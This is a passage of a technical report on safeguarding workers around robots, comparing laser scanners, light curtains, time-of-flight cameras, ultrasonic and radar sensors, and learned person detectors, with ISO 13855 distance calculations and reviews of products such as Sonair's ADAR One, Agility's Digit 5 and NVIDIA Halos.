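A judge that uses the monitor's camera cannot detect a worker the camera didn't record. Safety laser scanners and light curtains don't use the camera. They supply their own infrared light and stop the robot for any object in the area they monitor, so they work in a dark room and need no network trained to recognize people. But they monitor much less space than a camera. A scanner measures one thin slice of the cell, and a curtain covers only the line where people enter.

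### How a scanner detects an intrusion

A safety laser scanner repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. A laser sends out a short infrared pulse, and a rotating mirror points each new pulse in a slightly different direction within one plane.
2. Any object the pulse hits scatters some of the light back. The scanner times the round trip $t$ and computes the distance $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Light returns from 2 m away after about 13 billionths of a second.
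3. The distance and the mirror's angle give the object's position, which the scanner compares with a protective field that the installer has drawn.
4. If enough measurements in a row fall inside the field, the scanner switches off its outputs, and the robot stops.

The scanner has at least two outputs, and the robot may move only while all of them are on. An intrusion or a loss of power turns them all off, and a cut cable also removes the signal. If one output sticks on, another can still stop the arm, and the safety controller detects the fault by comparing the outputs.

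Faults such as a weak laser or an aging receiver are harder to notice. The scanner detects less light from a person's legs, and a simple device would register an empty floor. Scanners therefore test themselves. According to IEC 61496-3, the standard for these devices, a scanner with a rotating mirror can do this by measuring a reference object at a known position outside the protective field. If the reference looks too dim or appears at the wrong distance, the scanner locks its outputs off. The standard counts a fault as dangerous if it leaves the scanner able to detect only larger or brighter objects than before, or makes its position measurements less accurate.

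### How a curtain detects an intrusion

A light curtain has two facing columns. Infrared lamps in one column flash in turn, and a receiver in the other should detect each flash at a set moment. If a flash doesn't arrive, the curtain switches off its paired outputs.

The robot may run only while light reaches the receivers, so most faults have the same effect as an intrusion. A dead lamp, a dirty lens or a column knocked out of alignment cuts off the light, and the arm stops. The main danger is stray light reaching a receiver while something is blocking the beam. Timing the flashes and narrowing each receiver's field of view reduce this risk.

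A light curtain monitors a boundary, so someone who has stepped through it no longer breaks any beam. If the arm restarted as soon as the beams were clear, it could start beside a person inside the cell. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning these devices, therefore requires further protection wherever a whole person can get inside. The usual solution is a reset button outside the cell, and the standard requires the designer to check that nobody inside can reach the button.

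### What the test objects guarantee

Scanner makers must specify the smallest object their device detects, between 30 and 200 mm across. For a scanner with a single plane, the test object is a cylinder of that diameter, and the scanner must detect it anywhere in the field, moving or still. One way to meet this requirement is to space neighboring beams no more than half a diameter apart. With that spacing, a scanner that detects a 70 mm cylinder, about as thick as a slim lower leg, needs beams at most 35 mm apart. At a range of 4 m, that means a pulse about every half a degree.

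The test objects must also be dark. Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page from a company that makes black coatings for such targets, gives a reflectance of 1.6% to 2.0% at the laser's wavelength, based on an earlier version of the standard. Overalls that reflect 5% of infrared light send back almost three times as much as a 1.8% target at the same distance, so clothing that a depth camera fails to detect can be well within a scanner's limits. IEC 61496-3 bases its minimum on people's clothing and warns that a scanner may miss anything darker.

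The test object for a light curtain is an opaque rod, whose reflectance hardly matters because it only has to block a beam. The rod's diameter, called the curtain's resolution, is roughly the distance between beams plus the width of one lens. A curtain with 30 mm resolution detects a hand but might not detect a single finger.

Unlike a person detector's score, these tests specify an object that any laboratory can reproduce. But the scanner's guarantee does not cover a person outside its scanning plane.

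### How far from the arm

Suppose the robot has stopped 0.4 s after the sensor detects someone, as on the bench. ISO 13855 gives the distance $S$ between the sensor's field and the hazard zone, which for a fixed field is everywhere the arm can reach. Under the 2010 edition, with all lengths in millimeters, the formulas are

$$S_{\text{curtain}} = KT + 8(d - 14)$$

$$S_{\text{scanner}} = KT + (1200 - 0.4H)$$

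where $K$ is the person's speed, $T$ the total stopping time, $d$ the curtain's resolution (up to 40 mm) and $H$ the height of a horizontal scan plane. The last term in each formula allows for how far a person can reach before the device responds. A hand can slip a short way between a curtain's beams, while someone whose legs are still outside a scanner's field can lean over it with an outstretched arm.

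The calculation starts with a hand speed of 2,000 mm/s. For the curtain, this gives 928 mm. Because the result is above 500 mm, the standard permits a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s instead:

- A 30 mm curtain needs 640 + 8 × 16 = 768 mm, or about 0.77 m.
- A scan plane 300 mm above the floor needs 640 + 1,200 − 120 = 1,720 mm, or 1.72 m.

The 2024 edition changes the second result. *Parallel approach*, a calculation guide from the safety-sensor maker Leuze, sets the reach over a horizontal field at 1,200 mm regardless of the field's height. This raises the scanner's distance to 1.84 m, which matches the bench's protective separation distance only by coincidence.

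The curtain's distance seems to be unchanged. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) quotes the new formula for resolutions from 40 to 55 mm, $12(d - 40) + 208$. At 40 mm it gives 208 mm, the same as the old curtain formula. The new formula makes a large difference for a scanner mounted upright like a curtain, as the table shows.

| Device and position | 2010 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain, 30 mm resolution | 0.77 m | 0.77 m |
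| Scanner, flat, 300 mm above the floor | 1.72 m | **1.84 m** |
| Scanner, upright, 50 mm resolution | 1.49 m | **0.97 m** |
| Scanner, upright, 70 mm resolution | 1.49 m | 1.49 m |

A scanner also needs an allowance for measurement error. If that is 0.10 m, the flat scanner at the bench needs 1.94 m. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) reports that users often left the allowance out when they drew their fields, so a strip along the edge was unprotected. They had followed the configuration software and assumed that the scanner enforced the line shown on the screen.

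The standard's distances don't cover running, jumping or falling, and they apply only to people aged 14 or older. The standard also assumes that the arm stays inside its hazard zone. Szabo and colleagues had to add the robot's own travel when they adapted the formula for people who enter the robot's working area while it moves.

### Crawling underneath

The 2010 edition allowed a field up to 300 mm above the floor. DGUV reports that the 2024 edition lowers the limit to 200 mm for fields that only detect a whole person entering, and permits the old limit only where a risk assessment shows that 300 mm is enough.

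DGUV's research institute tested these heights with 43 school pupils aged 14 and over, who tried to crawl under an invisible field. At 300 mm, 41 of the 43 succeeded. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 got through, but at 200 mm only one did. The fastest crawled at about 0.4 m/s, so crossing the bench's 1.94 m field would take about 5 s.

Lowering the plane to 200 mm would also help the worker who lies down to look for a bearing, because their back, 250 mm above the floor, would now reach it. A thinner person or an outstretched arm could still be below the plane. At lower heights, though, an uneven floor, a cable or a dropped rag can stop the robot arm.

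People can also be above the scan plane. When a worker kneels on the benchtop to free a cable, a scanner set 200 mm above the floor detects only the bench's legs.

### Which failures the devices share with a camera

The table compares each device with a camera that feeds a person detector.

| Cause of a camera miss | Laser scanner | Light curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the line of sight | Shared behind fixed furniture; a new object in the field stops the arm | Not shared at the beams; the object itself stops the arm |
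| Darkness | Not shared | Not shared |
| Glare | Mostly not shared; strong infrared sources can interfere | Mostly not shared |
| Dark clothing | Shared only below the specified reflectance | Not shared |
| Shiny surfaces | Partly shared | Partly shared; a reflection can bypass a blocked beam |
| Unusual pose | Shared if the body is above or below the plane | Shared if the body passes under or over the beams |
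| Few such people in the training data | Not shared | Not shared |
| Dirty window or lens | The arm should stop | The arm should stop |
| Knocked mount | Partly shared; the plane can tilt away from people | Usually stops the arm |
| Fault in the safety controller or the robot's brakes | Shared | Shared |

Both devices need a clear optical path, and an object that blocks it stops the robot. IEC 61496-3 requires a scanner's field to include every point between the scanner and the field's edge, apart from a small region at the window. If someone wheels a part rack into the field, the scanner therefore detects the rack and stops the arm before the rack can hide anyone. A camera monitor that detects only people would let the arm keep moving, with a new blind region behind the rack.

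Furniture that was already there, such as a fixed rack, is different because the installer has to draw the field around it or the arm would never run. The space behind the rack is then outside the field, but the gap at least shows on the drawing, so an engineer can decide to close it with a panel or a second scanner.

Ambient light affects a laser scanner much less than it affects a color camera, though the standard requires tests with interfering lamps and with other scanners of the same design. Szabo and colleagues mounted their two scanners at slightly different heights so the lasers would not interfere with each other. The standard covers indoor use only, so a scanner that passes its tests may not work in direct sun beside an open loading door.

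Polished metal is harder for a scanner to detect than black cloth. A mirror-like surface can reflect nearly all of the pulse away from the scanner, and IEC 61496-3 warns that a scanner may not detect an object that scatters less light than the black test piece. Light can also bounce off a shiny wall on its way back, which lengthens its path and can make an object appear farther away than it is. The standard includes a test for this error. Its requirements also cite the standard for high-visibility clothing, presumably because of reflective vests.

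A shiny surface near a light curtain's beams can reflect light around a person to the receiver. The highest-grade curtains limit the beam's spread to about 2.5 degrees on either side. If their columns are 4 m apart, reflective surfaces must be at least 4 × tan 2.5° ≈ 0.17 m from the beams.

A film of dust on the scanner's window weakens every pulse, and the standard requires the scanner to detect any such loss and lock its outputs off. Dust in the air scatters light back and can look like an intrusion. Installers can reduce these false stops by making the scanner wait for several detections in a row, but this slows its response and makes the stop depend on every one of those detections. If a single scan detects a leg 99% of the time, five scans in a row all detect it only 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time. At 30 ms per scan, waiting for five scans instead of one also adds 0.12 s, during which a person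 walks another 0.19 m.

How much a scanner adds depends on how many of the people the camera-based monitor misses are also outside the scan plane. In the example where the monitor missed 1% of encounters, the judge missed 32% of those people as well, so both missed the same person in 0.32% of encounters. If 5% of the people the monitor misses are outside the scan plane and the scanner detects the rest, the monitor and scanner both miss the same person in 0.05% of encounters. That rate could be several times higher in a cell where people often lie on the floor to clean or make repairs. The scanner's performance level can't be used to estimate the rate, because it describes internal faults and not people outside the plane.

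### Ways around the field

Workers may bypass a sensor if it keeps interrupting them. In a virtual-reality experiment by DGUV's institute, 20 people assembled parts beside a simulated robot with an invisible protective field. Some kept well clear of the field. Others took shorter routes and were willing to enter it as long as that didn't slow the work much. An outer warning zone reduced violations more than a line on the floor did.

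Installers also have to leave a gap between the field and a wall, because the scanner sometimes measures the wall as if it were inside the field, which causes random stops. That gap can be wide enough to walk through. In DGUV's tests, ten adults tried to get past a field sideways along a wall. They needed about the same gap as for crawling underneath, but they moved faster, at up to 0.6 m/s. A short fence can close the gap.

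### What the extra protection costs

At the bench, a scanner would keep the arm stopped all day, because the worker stands about a meter from the arm, well inside the 1.94 m field. The integrator could leave the worker's usual place out of the field. The scanner would then protect visitors and colleagues approaching from the sides, but it would not back up the camera for the person who is nearest the arm most of the time. Alternatively, the scanner could limit the arm to a speed at which contact is acceptable, such as Svarny and colleagues' 0.42 m/s, whenever someone stands in the worker's usual place.

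A light curtain needs only 0.77 m, but it stops the arm each time a hand passes through. With a handover every two minutes, it would trip about 240 times in an eight-hour shift. If each stop and restart took 5 s, the arm would lose 20 minutes per shift.

Laser scanners and light curtains can't tell a person from a cart, and IEC 61496-3 explicitly excludes requirements for classifying objects. Because the devices don't classify objects, they are independent of a trained detector, but a pallet truck that cuts the corner of the field also stops production. The direction a person is moving makes no difference either. Under the separation rule that Szabo and colleagues tested, the arm stayed stopped while the person walked away, until the full distance was clear.

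*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* cites a survey of German system integrators in which 75% reported that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The survey measured opinions rather than lost output, but it helps explain why cameras are attractive.

### Setting the field from where people walk

That study, from the Fraunhofer institute IPA in Stuttgart, looked for a way to recover some of this time without replacing the scanner. A camera mounted in cells already protected by a laser scanner recorded where people walked over several shifts. Software marked each person as working at the cell or just passing by.

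A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep stopping it. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot then has to move more slowly or brake harder. For each possible field $j$, the researchers calculated the highest permitted speed $v_j$, replayed the recorded paths to estimate how often people would have stopped the robot, and chose the field with the lowest loss:

$$\text{loss}_j = c_s\,\lambda_j + c_p\left(1 - \frac{v_j}{v_{\text{nom}}}\right)$$

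Here $\lambda_j$ is the rate of stops, $v_{\text{nom}}$ is the robot's normal speed, and $c_s$ and $c_p$ are the cycle time lost to a stop and to slower motion.

With the bench's reaction and braking figures, a reach of 1.2 m and a measurement error of 0.1 m, the field has to extend 2.19 m from the arm at full speed and 2.10 m at 90% speed. Suppose 60 people per shift walk along an aisle 2.15 m away, and each stop delays the arm by 20 s. At full speed, the stops add up to 20 minutes per shift. Running at 90% speed avoids them and, if the arm is in motion for an hour per shift, adds less than 7 minutes. With only ten passers-by, full speed would be better.

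The method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m in one of the two factory cells. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across both, but two cells are too few for a general estimate. The gain is also smaller than the 26.5% reduction in task time that an earlier laboratory system achieved by continuously adjusting its zones.

The camera in this design can miss people without endangering them, because every proposed field already satisfies the distance formula for its speed, an engineer reviews the choice, and only the scanner stops the robot. The camera uses a version of OpenPose, so its map may well leave out crouching workers. If the camera misses people, the cell may get a less productive field. The two companies agreed to the trial only because the camera had no part in the safety signal.

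Even so, the team found no further test customers. Companies were worried about data protection and reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers suggest using the method at the planning stage, before anyone has approved a field.

### Curtains that follow the arm

A programmable light curtain is a research attempt to combine direct optical detection with a field that moves. *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (Ram, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them mounted on a ceiling to monitor four robot arms. Each device's mirror steers a thin sheet of infrared laser light while a camera reads one column of pixels at a time. The camera detects only what lies where the sheet crosses that column's view. The software can steer the mirror in step with the camera to trace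 almost any upright surface, such as a shell around the arm.

The software computes this shell from the arm's joint angles and updates it as the arm moves. Anything that touches the shell shows up as a bright spot, so the system needs no person detector. It detected a walking person and a thrown cap in all 20 trials each, but a paper ball in only 18 and a small toy brick in 15. Twenty successes are still consistent with missing up to 14% of people. The sensor is also less sensitive to dark objects, and no trials with dark clothing were reported.

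The table gives their median times from intrusion to standstill. The last row adds how far a person walks in that time.

| | Fixed, flat curtain | Curtain that follows the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detected | 42 ms | 143 ms |
| Stop command sent | 91 ms | 192 ms |
| Robot stopped | 374 ms | 475 ms |
| Distance walked at 1.6 m/s | 0.60 m | **0.76 m** |

A shell that fits tightly around the arm therefore can't prevent contact with someone walking toward it. The shell would have to be at least 0.76 m from the arm, about as far as an ordinary curtain at the bench. The real distance may be greater, because the system filters out interference from other sensors by stopping an arm only after more than four consecutive frames show an intrusion. At seven frames a second, five frames take 0.7 s, whereas the detection times in the table are for a single frame. With the filter on, the arm would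 stop after about 1.05 s, and the person would have walked 1.7 m.

Faster processing would help, since computing the shell took 130 ms per frame on a small, cheap computer. Ram and colleagues put the cost of their prototype at $1,000 to $2,000, compared with $50,000 to $100,000 for conventional laser-based systems. But the prototype has no safety certification. To protect people's eyes, it checks its mirror and laser once a second against a white sheet, much as a scanner checks its reference object, and switches itself off if the mirror fails. A safety-rated version would also have to stop the robots.

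### A stop signal that no network can cancel

A scanner works as a separate check only if its stop signal reaches the robot's safety controller directly. Each layer should be able to withdraw permission to move, and none should be able to restore permission that another has withdrawn:

$$\text{run} = \text{scanner clear} \;\land\; \text{monitor clear} \;\land\; \text{judge allows}$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and". If the judge overlooks the crouching worker and answers ALLOW, the scanner can still stop the arm.

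An integrator under pressure to reduce false stops, such as those caused by carts, might route the scanner's signal through the learned layer first. The arm would then stop only if the network also recognized a person. If the network missed someone, that miss would cancel the scanner's correct detection, much as in the Uber crash.

Even a very accurate network would undo most of the scanner's reliability. If it wrongly cancels one stop in 1,000 and there are 25 encounters an hour, it wrongly cancels a stop every 40 hours on average, far more often than performance level d allows. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) describes what a designer has to establish for a performance level, including the reliability of components, how well self-tests find faults, and the safety of the software. Anything that can block the stop signal belongs to the safety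 function and has to meet the same requirements.

Scanners and curtains can also depend on a camera in less visible ways. Many scanners store several fields and switch between them, and many curtains have a muting function that suspends them while a pallet passes. If a camera decides which field is active or when to mute the curtain, one misread image can switch off the protection just as a worker walks in behind the pallet. Safety-rated switches or the robot's own position should control field selection and muting instead. The judge may keep the arm stopped for longer, but restarting should always require the reset button, even when the judge outputs ALLOW.

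The learned layer can still save time without affecting the stop signal. After the scanner has stopped the arm, a VLM could tell the shift leader that a cart is standing in the left corner of the field, and someone could move the cart and press reset. If the VLM has mistaken a worker for a cart, that person finds the worker while the arm is still stopped.

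## Certified 3D cameras, ultrasound and radar, and their use on mobile robots

A light curtain suits the bench because the bench stays in one place. Suppose a wheeled robot with two arms brings the gearbox housings from a storeroom. It can't take a light curtain along, but it can carry a laser scanner in its base. However, the scanner monitors only one plane near the floor, and the robot's arms move at chest height.

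With the bench's speeds, reaction time and braking, the worker and the robot together cover 0.89 m before the robot stops. The scanner's field must also allow 1.20 m for the worker's reach and perhaps 0.70 m for the robot's outstretched arms, for a total of 2.79 m. A robot with that field would stop for almost everyone it met in an aisle. A sensor that measured the whole body would not need the allowance for reach, so 1.59 m would be enough.

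Time-of-flight cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar can all measure people in 3D. Like a scanner, they can stop the robot when any object is in a zone.

### Time-of-flight cameras

Many time-of-flight cameras vary the brightness of their infrared light in a regular wave. The returning light lags behind the outgoing light, and each pixel's distance follows from the lag:

$$d = \frac{c\,\varphi}{4\pi f}$$

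Here $c$ is the speed of light, $\varphi$ the lag as an angle and $f$ the frequency of the wave. At 20 MHz the lag repeats every 7.5 m, so a wall 8 m away can look like an object at 0.5 m and stop the robot unnecessarily. Measuring at a second frequency usually removes this error. Reflections off a shiny floor are more dangerous, because the light's longer path makes a person seem farther away, as with a laser scanner.

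Veo Robotics built its FreeMove system on such cameras. *3D sensors*, by Veo's co-founder Denenberg (2019), describes how FreeMove measured the space around a fixed robot arm 30 times a second and computed the protective separation distance from the robot's state, the people's positions and the system's delays. It also allowed for "possible undetected items", which suggests that it did not assume hidden space was empty. *KoARob*, by Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, reports that FreeMove has a safety certificate and sorts its measurements into background, robot, and person or unknown object, so it doesn't need to recognize a kneeling worker as a person.

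Each FreeMove camera contains two sensors. If one drifts or breaks, their readings differ and the system can stop the robot. But both receive light from a worker's overalls along almost the same path. If the fabric reflects too little infrared, both sensors fail to measure depth and their readings still match. The worker's safety then depends on whether the software treats missing depth as occupied space.

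McLeod (2026), in *Machine Guarding*, describes a newer fenceless system from Sensory Robotics that combines time-of-flight cameras with a safety controller. Buyers of any such combination should check whether the certificate covers the detection of people or only the controller.

Mounting these cameras on a mobile robot creates another problem because the background changes as the robot moves. A fixed system can compare each depth image with a stored one of the empty cell, but a mobile robot can't. It can still treat anything that rises above the floor as a possible person if it knows where the floor is. If the robot tilts by 2 degrees without registering it, the floor 2 m ahead appears 7 cm too high or too low. The software therefore has to ignore a layer at least that thick, which means it misses a hand flat on the floor. The back of a person lying down, at 20 to 30 cm, would still rise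 above this layer.

### Ultrasound and Sonair's certificate

The Norwegian company Sonair makes an ultrasonic sensor called ADAR One. It sends out sound too high for people to hear and times the echoes. An array of small microphones gives each echo's direction, because sound from the side reaches neighboring microphones at slightly different moments:

$$\Delta t = \frac{a \sin\theta}{v}$$

If microphones are 2 mm apart and sound travels at 343 m/s, an echo from 30 degrees to the side reaches one microphone 2.9 microseconds before the next. Vision Systems Design's *3D Ultrasonic Sensing Technology Could Boost Robot Safety Performance* explains that software repeats this calculation for all directions, so the sensor needs no moving parts. Sonair gives the sensor's range as 5 m. An echo from that distance takes 29 ms, during which a person walks about 5 cm.

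The certification body exida approved the sensor on June 29, 2026. The *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (exida, 2026) rates it at performance level d. The certified function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects in a protective zone if they are larger than a minimum size, called the device's detection capability. The certificate doesn't state this size, so a buyer has to look for it in the safety manual.

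exida also lists how often the hardware should fail. In a billion hours, it expects 2,801 dangerous failures that the sensor's self-tests detect and 150 that they don't. The self-tests thus find 95% of dangerous failures, and the remaining 150 give the certified rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 760 years of continuous operation. Like a scanner's rating, this rate leaves out misses by a healthy sensor, such as too faint an echo from a worker in a thick padded jacket.

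Outsiders will find it harder to check how Sonair showed that the sensor detects people. The usual standard for protective sensors, IEC 61496, describes test objects for devices that use light. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, says the company used the technology-neutral IEC 62998 to work out an acoustic equivalent. The certificate does not list IEC 62998 among the standards exida assessed the sensor against, but Sonair may have used the methods in IEC 62998 as evidence that the sensor meets the listed standards.

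Some of the publicity goes beyond what the certificate supports. The headline of New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* is hard to reconcile with FreeMove's certified 3D cameras. The article also quotes Sandven saying that the sensor works beneath any camera or AI system, "independently verifying that the space around a robot is safe". The certificate supports the narrower claim that the sensor detects large enough objects in a set zone. Wessling reports Sonair's claim to be the first ultrasonic sensor to meet these standards, although Pepperl+Fuchs already sold an ultrasonic safety sensor for uses such as driverless forklifts.

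Sandven's claim that ultrasound helps in glare, in poor light and around glass is plausible, because none of these affects sound much. But soft, thick clothing absorbs part of the sound, and a smooth panel at an angle reflects it away from the sensor. Sound also travels more slowly in cold air. If a sensor set for 20 °C entered a 5 °C storeroom without correcting for temperature, a worker 2.00 m away would appear to be 2.05 m away. Leaking compressed air also produces ultrasound, which could mask a weak echo. Pepperl+Fuchs advertises resistance to temperature and air currents, so makers can evidently handle some of these problems. An integrator should still ask for test results with padded clothing and an air hose running.

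### Radar

Many short-range radars send out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily and compare the echo with the wave going out at that moment. The wider the range of frequencies $B$, the better the radar separates objects at different distances:

$$\Delta d = \frac{c}{2B}$$

A radar with 1 GHz of bandwidth can separate objects 15 cm apart in range. At 60 GHz, a radar with an antenna 5 cm wide can separate objects in direction only if they are at least about 6 degrees apart, which is 0.3 m at a distance of 3 m. It could detect that a worker is close without showing which way a hand is reaching.

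Radar can detect some people whom all optical sensors would miss. Radio waves pass through dust, cardboard and thin plastic, so an empty crate that hides a crouching worker from a camera might barely weaken the radar echo. A metal gearbox housing, however, would block the radio waves. Metal walls and shelves produce false echoes, and software that suppresses echoes from stationary objects can also suppress the echo from a person lying still.

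Developers are already trying radar on humanoids. *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden* ("The humanoids' blind spot"; Stockhausen, 2026) shows a robot in a Stuttgart research factory with a radar from Waveye built into its chest.

The table assumes that each sensor stops the robot for any object in its zone and stands beside the color camera it backs up.

| Cause of a camera miss | Time-of-flight camera | 3D ultrasound | Radar |
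|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Glare | Partly avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Clothing | Shared if the fabric returns little infrared | Color irrelevant; thick, soft fabric weakens the echo | Mostly avoided |
| Unusual pose | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided while the person moves |
| Object in the line of sight | Shared | Shared | Partly avoided; metal still blocks the signal |
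| Main new weakness | Light that takes a longer path | Noise and uncorrected air temperature | False echoes from metal; coarse direction |

### Digit 5 has to tell a person from a pillar

A robot that stops for every object can't load a shelf, because it would stop before reaching the shelf. This gives makers of mobile robots a strong reason to use learned person detection in the safety function itself.

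Digit 5, a two-legged robot that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, appears to rely on AI to recognize people before its safety response begins. Agility's earlier models had to work behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can then stop or sit down. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says the robot must "first recognize I'm a human, not a stone pillar" and then act. If the software mistook a crouching worker for an object, the rest of the safety function might not activate.

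Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* supports this reading. It states that NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer will run the robot's "safe human detection functions" on board. It also commits Agility to measuring how well its AI models perform, monitoring them in use and identifying the causes of their failures, but it gives no results.

Stopping is also harder for a legged robot than for an arm on a bench. Agility Robotics says an early version of Digit depended on an external safety controller and fell over when communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on the robot and added a controlled stop, which keeps the power on until the robot has come to rest. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that this onboard controller has safety functions at performance level d. That rating is for a model earlier than Digit 5 and does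 not cover Digit 5's person detection.

A robot that takes longer to stop needs a sensor with a longer range. Suppose a humanoid 1.75 m tall walks toward a worker at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and takes another 1.0 s to stop. The worker walks 1.92 m in that time and the robot 0.70 m, so the gap between them shrinks by 2.62 m. If the robot might still topple, it needs about another 1.75 m, its own height. The total is 4.37 m, close to the 5 m range of Sonair's sensor. Sitting down would reduce the danger from a fall, but only after the robot had finished sitting.

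Agility's document and the launch report leave out much of what an outside engineer would need:

- which sensors feed the person detection, and whether any of them is safety-rated
- whether any sensor can stop the robot without the software first recognizing a person
- how often the detection misses people who are crouching, lying down or partly hidden
- how long the robot takes to stop or sit

Experience with the older models can't fill these gaps. Claims Journal reports that Digit has operated for more than 65,000 hours, but it did so behind barriers. Even 65,000 hours among people without a dangerous failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 22,000 hours, and that upper bound is about 46 times the limit for level d.

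In October, Agility added protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that includes a handheld stop device and systems that extend the robot's perception beyond its own sensors. The handheld device doesn't depend on the robot's person detector, but it works only if someone notices the danger in time. Koetsier gives 2027 as the shipping date, but eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* gives December 2026 for the first customer deliveries.

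### Halos: site cameras that can mute a forklift's sensors

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics in June, with Agility as its first user. Halos combines the IGX Thor computer with safety software and reference designs. The computer contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, so that a crash in the AI software can't stop the safety logic.

One reference design uses cameras mounted around a worksite instead of on the robot. The technical description from NVIDIA divides it into four steps:

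1. Learned software detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and turns their movements into events, such as "entered the loading area".
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections, dim lighting and images unlike those the software learned from.
3. Another program combines events from several cameras, discards late ones and forwards those that reach a high confidence threshold.
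4. Fixed logic on the safety island stops the robot, changes its speed or temporarily mutes its onboard safety sensors.

In NVIDIA's main example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer. Its onboard sensors keep detecting cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The logic therefore mutes these sensors when the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. When a worker enters the area, an event unmutes the sensors.

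Learned perception is part of this safety path. If it misses a crouching worker, no event reaches the safety island, and the logic correctly applies its rule for an empty area. The isolated processor protects against computing faults but not against a missing event. The confidence threshold adds another risk, because it could suppress a low-confidence detection of a person just when the onboard sensors should come back on.

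Muting also removes the benefit of having two layers. In the earlier example, adding a scanner cut the rate of missed people from 1% of encounters to 0.05%. If the cameras mute the scanner whenever they find nobody, the rate returns to 1%.

The monitor in the second step addresses a common cause. If the lights dim or steam covers a lens, the system switches the onboard sensors back on, which protects even people the cameras have missed. The monitor is less likely to help when a pallet blocks a clean, well-lit camera's view of someone. A safety-rated sensor at the entrance to the loading area could cover that case if only that sensor could permit muting.

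NVIDIA describes the forklift example as a safety concept that the testing company TÜV Rheinland inspected, which is less than a certificate for a working installation. NVIDIA's own accredited laboratory inspects customers' products before an outside body certifies them. The software for the site-camera design is public, but the application note on using the computer and its software for safety is available only under a confidentiality agreement. NVIDIA's description includes no miss rates.

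### The case for learned detection

Sensors that react to any object cause delays, and they also can't allow a hand near the gripper while keeping a head away from it. Bermuth and colleagues, at the University of Augsburg, argue that close collaboration requires this distinction, and that several learned detectors together can be reliable enough to make it.

Their system has five stereo cameras around a cell where a large KUKA robot places returned parcels in front of a worker. Three programs each estimate the positions of the worker's joints. VoxelKeypointFusion first draws a box around each person and then combines joint positions from several views. PlaneSweepPosePlus finds people and joints in one step and estimates depth by comparing views. SimpleDepthPose finds only visible joints and reads their distances from the depth images, so a single camera can be enough. A program that needs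 a box may lose a person when few joints are visible, while one that relies on depth images works less well when the depth data is noisy. The researchers chose the three so that one might succeed where another failed.

They tested the programs on 1,100 labeled images of ten people. They counted a person as missed if a program's estimate was off by more than 0.5 m on average.

| Program | People missed | Detections matching nobody | Images processed per second |
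|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelKeypointFusion | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.2 |
| PlaneSweepPosePlus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 8.6 |
| SimpleDepthPose | **0%** | 11.1% | 22.7 |

No program placed every joint within 0.5 m of its true position, so the researchers tried two ways of combining their outputs. The first stops the robot unless all three programs report the same number of people in nearly the same positions. In the images it accepted, every joint was within 0.45 m of its estimated position, but it would have stopped the robot in 21% of images. The second treats every position that any program reports as occupied. It needed a margin of only 0.30 m, but it produced many false positions, with 12% of the reported joints more than 0.5 m from any real joint.

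Both rules are conservative. If two programs miss a worker, the first rule still stops the robot because the counts differ, and the second still treats the worker's space as occupied.

Bermuth and colleagues conclude that the system detected people and their joints "with 100% reliability" in the short time tested so far. The test is too small to show that the miss rate is very low. Even if all 1,100 images were independent, the true miss rate could still be 0.27% with no misses observed. The images actually came in runs of a few seconds, at ten per second. If each run lasted three seconds, there were only about 37 runs, and a miss rate of up to 8% per run would fit the result. The workers were also only sorting parcels, so the images probably show few, if any, people lying on the floor.

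The three programs also share causes of failure. All of them detect joints in color images from the same cameras, so a dark room could make all three fail at once. The proposed remedy is to control the setting. The employer can choose the workers' clothing, and the designer can improve the lighting and add cameras. This is reasonable for a single cell but much less so for a robot that travels through storerooms and loading bays.

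The researchers put their system in Category B, the most basic structure in ISO 13849, because all three programs feed a single channel and its self-tests would find less than 60% of dangerous failures. Certifying a performance level would require evidence that dangerous failures are at least three years apart on average. They suggest collecting this evidence where other safeguards already protect people. They also suggest splitting the risks, so that a system at performance level d controls the robot's speed and position while the person detection needs only level b, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures per hour. In their cell, this split depends on the robot moving slowly and people having plenty of room to step aside.

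Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* project pairs a learned detector with simpler, conventional motion detection. Its camera system distinguishes people from automated vehicles. The robot arm runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on which of three zones a person is in, but it doesn't slow down for vehicles. The motion detection adds a second check for people who are partly concealed or look unfamiliar, for instance in protective gear.

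Motion detection should catch a kneeling worker whom the network doesn't recognize if the worker moves, but it can't catch someone lying still. If it uses the same camera images as the network, it also needs the same light and line of sight. The system also has to ignore the motion of vehicles, so it could miss a worker walking close behind one. PROTECT is a prototype without published test results, and its researchers call the safety of AI components an open issue and want advice on it from industry and certifiers.

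### What the draft of IEC 62998-1 would require

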